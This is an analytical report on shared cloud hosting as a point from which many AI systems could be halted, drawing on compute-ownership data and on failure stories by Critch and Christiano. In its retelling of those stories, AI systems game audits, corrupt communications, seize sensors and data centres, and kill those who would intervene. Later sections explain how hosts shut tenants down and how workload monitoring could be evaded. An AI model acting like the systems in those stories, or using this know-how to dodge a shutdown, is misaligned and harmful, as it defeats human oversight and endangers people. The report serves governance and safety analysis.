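# Shared cloud hosting as a point of control and of failure beneath many AI systems

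## Why do stories of failure with many AI systems assume that nobody can stop them?

Cloud hosting companies rent out computers over the internet, so a company that needs processing power does not have to build its own data centre. Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent computers this way, and a few companies own much of the hardware that large AI systems need. Two AI systems from rival developers can therefore run in the same building, even if they serve different customers.

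Researchers who study how AI could lead to catastrophe sometimes write failure stories, scenarios that help them test their assumptions. Some of these stories are set in a multipolar world, where many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. (In a unipolar world, one does.) No single system causes the disaster in a multipolar story, so turning off any one system would not prevent it. People see the trouble coming, or could, but the systems keep running. However, if most of the systems run in a few data centres, the centres' owners might be able to turn them all off.

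### The layers beneath an AI service

Suppose a clerk at a shipping firm asks an AI assistant to rebook a delayed container. The assistant's software sends the request to the company that developed the underlying AI model. The model is a very large file of numbers, and the copy that handles the request often sits in the memory of specialised chips in a data centre that someone else owns. The chips run the request through the model to produce an answer, which goes back to the clerk or, if the firm lets the assistant act alone, straight to the port's booking system.

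Four parties make those few seconds possible. The shipping firm is the user. The model developer is a tenant, meaning a customer whose systems run on another company's machines. The host is the company that owns or operates the data centre. The fourth party is the chip maker, which sold the processors earlier. The chips perform inference for the clerk, which means they run a finished model to produce answers or actions. Training, the process that creates the model, came before and may have happened in another data centre. Inference and training both need compute, the processing capacity of such chips.

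A halt is a deliberate stop of AI systems across many owners, unlike an outage, which is accidental. The effect of a halt depends on whether it stops training or inference. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, the clerk's AI assistant would go on rebooking containers. Stopping an economy that AI already runs would require stopping inference.

The number of companies shrinks towards the bottom of this stack. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, call compute a core dependency of large-scale AI and find that one firm or a small handful controls key points of the supply chain. One company can also occupy several layers. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes established technology firms with control over computing infrastructure, training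 data, models and the channels that bring products to customers. Its concern is competition, because such firms can in effect pick winners and losers. But a firm that can cut off one AI company's access to machines can presumably do the same to all its customers, which is the power a halt would require.

Governments already use compute to influence who can build and use AI. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, mention states that invest in domestic capacity, control the flow of compute to competing countries and subsidise access for certain sectors. None of these measures stops a system that is already running.

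### Two stories from 2021

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story he calls the Production Web. Competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that adopt it outcompete those that don't, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The mostly automated companies begin to trade with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human staff at most of these companies, and the staff leave with generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Customers have little to complain about because goods are cheap and plentiful. Each company roughly maximises production in its own sector, but the objectives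 that drive its software are opaque and do not include keeping people alive. Industry eventually uses up or ruins resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed but the same ending. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, the banks automate too and keep up with the traffic. Version 1d moves faster, and its actors are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by software and trade through self-executing contracts. By early in the second year, some of them are covering the Earth with factories.

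Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) appeared a week after Critch's post. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and in his story the systems learn to pursue something slightly different. They run factories, warehouses and shipping, invest money and design weapons. Humans can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. Mishaps occur early on. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications that would reveal the loss.

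People repair each of these faults, and the repairs work. They add penalties for fraud that comes to light later, then more cameras, then auditors to check the auditors. For years life improves by every available measure. But all this training rewards the machines when no trouble is reported, and eventually they secure that result directly. They take over the sensors and the data centres, replace the training data with images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene.

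### Four obstacles to a halt

In Critch's story, people know what is happening but cannot act, while in Christiano's they can act for a time but do not. The two stories contain four different reasons why nobody halts the systems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Critch gives a physical reason. By the time humanity is certain that the companies are working against its survival, their facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. Versions 1a to 1c don't specify what the defences are or whom they were meant to keep out. In version 1d, three of the DAOs divide the planet into sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two in case of a future war. These fortifications also keep people out. However, the defended sites are mines and factories, and the model that controls a factory may run somewhere else.

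A second reason appears in version 1c, where people do ask their governments to shut the web down and return to an economy that humans run. Governments find no way to do this short of civil war, and their opponents would include the people who depend on the companies to survive. The companies don't need an army of robots, because people who get their food and housing from automated firms will resist a shutdown themselves. The courts are no help either, because antitrust law in the story depends on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting nearly everything for next to nothing. Later writers have called this kind of slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

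At the midpoint of Christiano's story, people are frightened and still understand the machinery well enough to shut it all down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts investigate. The obstacle is rivalry between states. No country can stop alone without accepting military irrelevance, so the United States would have to get China to stop too. Version 1c of the Production Web contains a milder form of the same trap, in which countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or decline. In Christiano's story, the forecasts of what would happen to a country that stopped alone come from the AI systems themselves. These forecasts may well be accurate, but nobody outside the system can check them.

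The last obstacle is that nobody can tell when to stop the systems. In Christiano's story, machines built the sensors and maintain the communications network that carries the readings. To find out whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons, a person has to ask another AI system. Human inspectors who take a factory apart find robots and components that they cannot interpret. People also train AI watchdogs to be suspicious, but these always report a danger that they cannot demonstrate, and the public grows numb to them. In a talk two years later, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects other AI systems to do most of the detecting and correcting of bad behaviour by AI, including law enforcement, because decisions will come too fast for people. He does not regard this as bad in itself, and his optimistic futures have the same feature. But the AI systems that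 monitor for bad behaviour could fail together with the ones they monitor.

These obstacles arise at different times. In Christiano's story, people at first understand enough to stop the machines but hold back because of the rivalry with China, and by the time the machines turn on them, they have lost that understanding too. In Critch's, people become certain of the danger only after the facilities have become impossible to attack. A halt might be feasible only early on, when the case for it looks weakest because new homes are going up everywhere and no harm is visible.

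### When another company takes over the role

Beyond his individual storylines, Critch wanted to draw attention to what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest continue and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if its leader changes several times on the way.

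In the Production Web, competition lets other firms replace one that is shut down. Suppose a regulator closes the most dangerous of ten automated logistics firms in a market. Its customers still need their goods moved, so they go to the other nine. Those firms face the same pressure to be fast and cheap that made the closed firm dangerous, and one of them grows to take its place. This is why Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down "this or that AI system or company" will not avert the outcome. He proposes reducing the competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding ways for firms and states to cooperate, alongside work on the individual systems.

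The argument depends on quick replacement. One reviewer of the post on the forum LessWrong admired it greatly but thought this assumed too efficient an economy, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes push back. If the reviewer is right, closing one company would delay events for longer than Critch allows, though it would not change their overall direction.

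Each of the nine surviving logistics firms can take over the tenth's customers only if it has the compute to serve them. If all ten rent from one host and the host stops them all, none of them is left to fill the gap. The host is closer to the pavement under Critch's walkers than to one of the walkers, because all ten firms depend on it. A replacement would have to come from another host or from a company with its own hardware, and how much of that capacity exists can change from year to year.

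The closest precedent for this reasoning is AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short post about how to slow AI down. It imagines an industry in which five companies each control one layer: making chips, maintaining operating systems, collecting data, training base models and refining those models. Any of the five could slow the whole industry, because the others would have no competitor to turn to. This works less well if one company owns several layers, since it can then carry on without anyone else's consent. The firms CSET describes, which span infrastructure, models and distribution, are much closer to this case than to one company per layer.

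The post offers only limited support because it deals with the development of new systems, and even there it concedes that no single layer could stop progress completely, since there is more than one way to make progress. It also assumes a supplier that is itself alarmed and wants to slow down. The real market also has several competing hosts. If one host acted alone and cut off its tenants, they would move to a rival, and Critch's argument would then apply one layer down, to hosts instead of logistics firms.

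A few hosts can negotiate together, though, in a way that thousands of automated companies cannot. Critch himself remarks that it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. A comment under *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* gives the reason to doubt that this would go smoothly. In a graph of who depends on whom in the AI industry, the hubs are the places to cut, but profits also collect there, so that is where resistance to regulation will have the most money behind it.

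### Who owns the machines in the stories

Neither Critch nor Christiano says who owns the data centres. The slow versions of the Production Web hardly mention physical computers. Critch mentions computing resources only in version 1d, where the DAOs get them through deals with human companies, many made within the first weeks. At that stage the DAOs are renting machines from human companies, which could presumably end the contracts. Critch does not say why they don't, though perhaps nobody is worried yet. The companies would have little time to act in any case, since work on the DAOs' own fortified facilities begins within six months.

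In Christiano's story, the chance to stop the AI systems ends even sooner. Near the start, while humans still understand what is going on, AI systems are already commissioning giant clusters of computers. Automated finance pays for the clusters, robots build them, and new chip factories go up at unprecedented speed. Yet at the end the machines have to seize data centres, so somebody else must still have had some control over those centres until then, though Christiano doesn't explain who.

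He then sketches two variants in which the data centre matters even more. In the first, an AI system might care only about the numbers that enter its own training process, so it would need to capture only the hardware on which it runs, not every sensor on Earth. In the second, it might have some unrelated goal and behave well until it has the power to pursue that goal, when it would have to prevent people from reclaiming the resources it controls. In both variants, the AI system and people would fight over the host's building. Christiano also says in the 2023 talk that a model has nothing to gain from taking over its cluster as long as it can expect a human to come in and put things right. This deterrent works only if a human can still get into the building.

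Christiano and Critch present their stories as thought experiments, which limits what can be concluded from them. Christiano puts his story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his own expectations on each of three counts: alignment turns out somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He chose this unlikely case because it isolates one kind of failure. He also thinks the pace, about three years from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one, is a bit fast, and he doubts that society would be so orderly. He thinks a messier story, with AI systems openly committing fraud and institutions breaking down early, is likely enough to be worth writing. In that version, people would have clearer reasons to call a halt, but the institutions needed to carry it out would be weaker. In the talk he calls takeover outcomes of the general kind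 fairly plausible, at "tens of percent", and his conclusions somewhat speculative. Critch takes no position on speed and asks readers to look at the process, whatever the plot. The stories don't mention data centres, but that doesn't prove that either man considered the host's ability to switch systems off and rejected it, since the stories may simply have been about something else.

The gap still needs filling, because a shared host would affect the four obstacles very unevenly. Walls around a factory matter less if the model that runs it is hosted in someone else's building, hundreds of kilometres away. An off switch that is easy to reach would not make people less dependent on the machines, and one that stopped everything at once would hurt more people. An American host cannot switch off a data centre in China. A host can also measure how hard its chips are working without learning whether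 the work is for consumer goods or weapons.

Concentration is also dangerous in itself, apart from any story of AI failure. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's hosting business, took down many online platforms. Carrigan (2025) then asked, in *A single point of failure for all the world's digital infrastructure*, whether one cloud might come to host all the world's computation, or two clouds for two rival empires. A halt would be easiest to carry out in such a world, but an accident could also cause one without anyone deciding to. Which of the four obstacles does shared hosting remove, and how much more fragile does it make everything that runs on it?

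## How much of the world's AI hardware do a few companies own?

A few hosts could halt most AI systems only if they owned most of the machines. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace. These five American companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Their share was 63% in early 2024, and it rose even as the number of chips grew several times over.

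Google is the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of simple (8-bit) operations it can perform per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) v7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. TPUs, which Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The other four companies have bought most of their AI compute from Nvidia.

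H100-equivalents count operations and ignore a chip's memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A company with a quarter of the H100-equivalents may therefore have more or less than a quarter of the world's ability to run AI systems, which matters for a halt.

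### How the estimate works

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses chip companies' reported revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides these among the buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and Huawei's to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers.

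Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among the customers using analysts' estimates, such as the research firm Omdia's figures of 485,000 Nvidia AI chips bought by Microsoft in 2024 and 224,000 by Meta. It then compares the result with what each company spent on equipment and buildings, and adjusts it if necessary. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending in a year when the company was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

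These estimates could be wrong for several reasons. The figures for Oracle before 2025 rest on little evidence, and a significant minority of chips are in an "Other" group that is not fully broken down. Chip makers also record sales before the chips are running. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

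In an earlier edition, Epoch AI put the five companies' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction that probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group, which made the world total about 5% too large. With that error, a true share of 71% would have appeared as about 68%. Later that month, Epoch AI added an estimate of chips smuggled into China, which would have lowered the five companies' share slightly.

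Epoch AI assigns ownership of chips to the company that controls them, without using strict legal criteria. Outside investors own part of some data centres. Oracle leases its data centres and spends the "vast majority" of its investment budget on the equipment inside. The chips and the building can therefore belong to different companies, either of which might be able to stop the machines.

### Owners, users and hosts

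When the shipping clerk asks an AI assistant to rebook a container, the request might run on a chip that Oracle owns and OpenAI rents. That chip counts toward both Oracle's share of ownership and OpenAI's share of use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

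| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

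SpaceXAI was an independent company called xAI until SpaceX, the rocket company, bought it in 2026. CoreWeave is a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

OpenAI's figure is the best documented because the company has disclosed how much power its computers draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out which Nvidia chips that power would support. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave almost the same figure, 1.64 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide their chips between AI research and other work.

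According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own "virtually all" of the AI chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 40% of the median estimate for all the hardware Anthropic used.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the compute in operation if 16 million is the right total. The rest serves smaller AI developers, image and video generators, scientific models and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Recommender systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI. Much of the hyperscalers' 71% therefore runs software quite different from the automated managers in Critch's Production Web.

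The most useful figure for a halt would be each host's share of the world's inference, but nobody appears to publish it. Data on how AI companies use their compute give some idea. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research, which suggests that about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users, nearly all of them rented. Anthropic used more than half of its compute for research and training.

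Cloud companies also run copies of these models and sell access to them. Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet. OpenAI does not operate those machines, so it may not be able to turn them off. Copies of Anthropic's Claude on other companies' services account for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which includes running its Gemini models for companies.

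Together, these figures suggest that most inference for the five leading developers ran on machines owned by seven companies: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX. No comparable list exists for the many smaller developers, or for firms that run published models on their own computers.

### Why cloud revenue is a poor substitute

Press reports often measure the power of cloud companies by revenue rather than hardware. Spending on cloud infrastructure rose 43% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). It reached $167.7 billion the following quarter, according to the same firm's figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26% of the market that quarter, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%.

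*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the three companies' combined share was 61%, almost the same as a year earlier, though Amazon had lost three percentage points and Google had gained three. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each.

Amazon ranks first by cloud revenue and Google ranks first by AI chips, because cloud revenue is not a direct measure of AI hardware. Only about a third of the cloud market consists of services specifically for AI. The rest includes the ordinary computing behind websites and company databases. Revenue also leaves out machines that a company keeps for its own use. Meta, for example, has no cloud division but owns more than a tenth of the world's AI compute.

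Anthropic's place in the top ten is odd for the opposite reason. It sells access to its models and counts as a cloud provider, but the models run on other companies' chips. Customers pay Anthropic, which pays the chips' owners, so one chip can bring in revenue for two companies. Google Cloud's reported revenue also includes sales of TPUs to other data-centre operators. A halt would depend on who controls the machines, so the ownership estimates, despite their gaps, are a better guide than revenue, which shows who gets paid for computing.

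### The effective number of owners

Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's share of a market and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum is the effective number of companies, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. Ten companies with 10% each give a sum of 0.1 and an effective number of ten. If one of the ten had 91% and the other nine had 1% each, the effective number would be 1.2.

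Epoch AI's estimates put Google's share of the world's AI compute at about 25%, Meta's at about 12%, and the combined share of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at 34%. Those three companies' purchases from Nvidia, together with Amazon's own Trainium chips, suggest that Microsoft has roughly 16%, Amazon 12% and Oracle 6%.

| Owner | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 0.0625 |
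| Microsoft | 16% | 0.0256 |
| Amazon | 12% | 0.0144 |
| Meta | 12% | 0.0144 |
| Oracle | 6% | 0.0036 |
| All Chinese companies, as one owner | 5% | 0.0025 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 0.0009 |
| Others, as many small owners | 21% | close to 0 |

The squared shares add up to 0.124, so the effective number of owners is about eight. If a single company owned everything in the last row, the number would fall to six. A different split between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would hardly change the figure of eight. If their shares were 20%, 10% and 4%, for instance, it would be between seven and eight.

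The same calculation for the five developers, using each one's share of their combined compute, gives an effective number of 4.5, so there are no more leading developers than owners of the hardware. An official who wanted to stop the best-known models would need to call either five developers or seven hosts. Google, Meta and SpaceX are on both lists.

Shared hosting would matter more for the other users of AI compute. Thousands of firms can build products on a few models, and smaller developers also rent machines. An official might struggle to identify them all, but their hosts need to keep track of them for billing. This large group of users is closer to the Production Web, with its many automated companies.

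### The chip makers

Chip design is concentrated in even fewer companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world's total. Google's TPUs made up about another fifth, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei made up most of the rest. These shares put the effective number of chip designers at about two.

Google's share may be growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was twice the previous quarter's total and equal to a tenth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

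Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design processors but do not manufacture them, and they depend on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for their leading AI chips. US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies mainly on Chinese factories. Since Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute and Huawei made only part of that, TSMC has presumably produced well over 90% of the total. TSMC therefore has great influence over how many new chips are made, but other companies own the chips it has already delivered.

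China has a small and largely separate stock of AI hardware. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after new US controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

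A later estimate, which Epoch AI published in October 2026 from customs records, puts China's share higher. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Smuggling may account for part of the gap between the two estimates of China's share. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Even with the higher estimate, an agreement among the American owners would cover most of the world's AI compute, but China's would keep running, which is what the Americans fear in Christiano's story.

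### A market with more than a hundred providers

Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) describes a much more open market. The consultancy found over 100 providers of compute for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, paid for the study. The consultancy says that its clients choose the research question but that the findings are its own.

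The study cites two surveys as evidence that customers have a choice. In one, by Google Cloud, 93% of those developing or using AI got compute from several sources, either multiple cloud companies or a mix of cloud and their own machines. In the other, by the research firm IDC, almost half of respondents mainly used their own machines to develop and run generative AI. If small and medium-sized users behave like this, much inference takes place outside the large clouds, but these percentages don't measure how much compute each respondent uses.

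Its headline figure is compatible with Epoch AI's. If 95 providers shared the 29% that the hyperscalers do not own, the effective number of owners would still be about eight, because such small shares add almost nothing when squared. The consultants acknowledge that they could not establish whether all the providers' services could replace one another. In a footnote, they cite an estimate from the research firm IoT Analytics that the three largest cloud companies might account for nearly 96% of new AI projects in public clouds.

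Some of the study's evidence is also out of date. Its research ended in June 2025, and it cited falling prices as a sign of competition. The hourly rent for a popular AI chip had dropped from a peak of $8 in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. But by May 2026, Epoch AI was reporting that rents had risen by about 30% since the start of the year because computing capacity was scarce. A customer whose host cuts it off can move to one of the hundred other providers only if that provider has chips to spare.

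### What could change the shares

Epoch AI's ownership estimates end in December 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues through 2026, chips sold that year will make up around 60% of total computing power by December. Ownership shares could then look quite different, even if no existing chips change hands.

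Specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, which the industry calls neoclouds, may take some of the hyperscalers' share. Their revenue rose 205% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025), which forecast revenue of almost $180 billion a year by 2030. Synergy's newer forecast, *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031*, is much higher. Customers other than the hyperscalers also led the growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to Nvidia's accounts. But Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and re-rents them to its own customers, so a customer's host may still be Microsoft when a neocloud owns the hardware.

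Developers are also starting to buy chips. Anthropic planned to acquire a large number of TPUs in 2026, and OpenAI has reportedly considered investing in hardware. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google has begun to place TPUs in data centres owned by customers and other companies, including through supply agreements with Oracle and Crux AI. A developer that owned both its chips and its data centre would not depend on a host that could cut off its service.

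SpaceX has moved in the other direction, from developing AI to also renting out data centres. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Google also rents from SpaceX. These deals add another host, but they also make Anthropic and Google depend on a direct competitor.

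Governments could add more owners. Under its April 2025 plan, the European Commission aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources for AI, including for up to five very large data centres that it calls gigafactories. But the hyperscalers are investing far more. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and were on course for $770 billion over the year.

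The use of compute may become more concentrated even if its ownership does not. OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for perhaps 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, unless the chip industry could no longer supply them at that pace.

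## What can a cloud host, a chip maker or a power supplier switch off?

A cloud host can stop one customer's machines within minutes without affecting its other customers. A chip maker can refuse to deliver new chips, but it has almost no control over the ones it has already sold. A power company can cut off a whole data centre, though the centre may have its own generators. In an emergency, officials would therefore probably call the host first, if it was willing to help.

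### How a host stops a tenant

Suppose a host has to stop the developer whose model answers the shipping clerk's requests. The mildest measure is to suspend the developer's account, which prevents the developer from logging in, renting more machines or changing the ones it has. Whether machines already running stop at once depends on the host's procedures.

The developer's programs also carry credentials, such as digital keys, which they present whenever they fetch stored data or use another of the host's services. The host can revoke these credentials, though some are temporary passes that remain valid for hours unless the host blocks them separately. A model already in a chip's memory may not need credentials to keep answering requests, so the clerk might not notice any difference yet.

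To stop the model itself, the host uses its control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures customers' machines. Many customers rent virtual machines, which are shares of a physical computer, and the host's software can end a virtual machine whatever the program inside it is doing. Large AI developers often rent whole computers, which the host can turn off through a small management processor built into each server. One such command takes seconds, and shutting down thousands of servers probably takes minutes.

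The order of these steps matters because large AI services replace failed machines automatically. If a host stopped the machines before suspending the account, new ones might start up in another building. This kind of shutdown is reversible because the model's parameters remain in storage.

The host could instead leave the machines on and cut their network connection. It controls the switches and firewalls outside the tenant's machines, so the tenant's software can't restore the link. The clerk would get an error message, and an AI agent could no longer send orders to the port. Investigators could still examine the contents of the machines' memory, which a shutdown would erase.

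The bluntest option is to disconnect the whole building from the network or from its power. This shuts down every tenant's systems, including those of any hospital or payroll company that shares the site with the AI developer. A host would have little reason to do this unless its control plane had failed or somebody else had taken it over, as the machines do at the end of Christiano's story.

These measures work only on the host's own machines. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so if only one acted, OpenAI could move some of its work to the other two.

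In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) consider it highly feasible for a host to cut off a particular customer. Hosts control their hardware both physically and through software, and they already cut customers off routinely. But the paper concludes that a host cannot, for now, cut off a particular model wherever it runs unless it looks at its customers' code or data.

### What a host knows about its tenants

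To bill its customers, a host collects their names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which they log in. It also records which machines each customer rents and for how long, which customers can hardly falsify. To keep its data centres running properly, it measures how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues compiled this list from hosts' privacy policies and from conversations with large and small hosts. Hosts typically cannot inspect their customers' code and data. They design their services that way because few companies would otherwise put their trade secrets on someone else's computers.

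A host may still not know who is using its machines, because the customer may be a shell company or may rent them out to someone else. If Microsoft rents machines from a neocloud and then rents them out again, the neocloud knows only that Microsoft is its customer. Banks face a similar problem and investigate who really owns their riskier customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts could do the same for the few customers who rent enough machines to train a leading model.

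Finding out what a tenant's machines are doing is harder, but hosts can make a good guess at the type of work from the outside. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns while sending little to the internet, whereas inference constantly exchanges data with users. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained on such measurements distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

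That accuracy may not survive in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Even 95% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a host runs 10,000 workloads and a regulator wants to stop 100 of them. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A tenant could reduce the accuracy further by changing its software to disguise the work, though this would probably make the software slower.

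Even with a perfect classifier of workload types, a host might not know what a workload is for. Two companies might use the same model on the same type of machine, one to plan deliveries of medicine and the other to design weapons, and their power use and data traffic could look alike. The host could tell that both were running inference and could stop both, but it would not know which one to leave running.

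Hosts routinely offer customers encryption for data in storage and in transit across the network. But a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and the computer's owner could in principle read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected area of the chip that even the host's administrators cannot look into. Nvidia offers it on its H100 and B200 chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI during inference, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not yet offer confidential computing to customers who send requests to a model.

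If tenants ran their models inside an encrypted, protected area, the host could not see the model or the requests. It would still know who was paying, how many chips were busy and how much data went in and out, and it could still turn the machines off. Encryption therefore does little to prevent a halt, but it makes a selective one harder. The protected area can also issue a cryptographic certificate of what it is running, which a tenant might use to prove that its machines run an approved model without showing the host anything else.

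Hosts know much more when they run the model themselves. Google and Amazon sell access to other developers' models and choose which model to load. For some of the most capable models on its Vertex AI service, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, according to Ansari. Google could switch off Claude Mythos and leave the other models running. But copies hosted this way account for only about a tenth of the compute Anthropic uses.

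### Hosts as enforcers of AI rules

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can regulate AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect. Their owners can stop people from using them, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Only a few companies make the chips.

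Heim and colleagues apply this reasoning to hosts, which they want to turn into intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board, and banks report suspicious payments. Hosts would have four roles:

- As securers, they would protect models from thieves.
- As record keepers, they would store information about who used how much compute.
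- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their machines were doing what they had declared.
- As enforcers, they would restrict or end access for customers who broke the rules.

The main argument for this arrangement is that there are far fewer large hosts than banks, and each serves several AI companies. Hosts can also ignore nearly all their customers, because only a handful rent enough machines to build or run a leading model at scale. A host could enforce the rules without cutting a customer off completely, by stopping a single workload, or by reducing the number of chips available until the customer produced the right permit.

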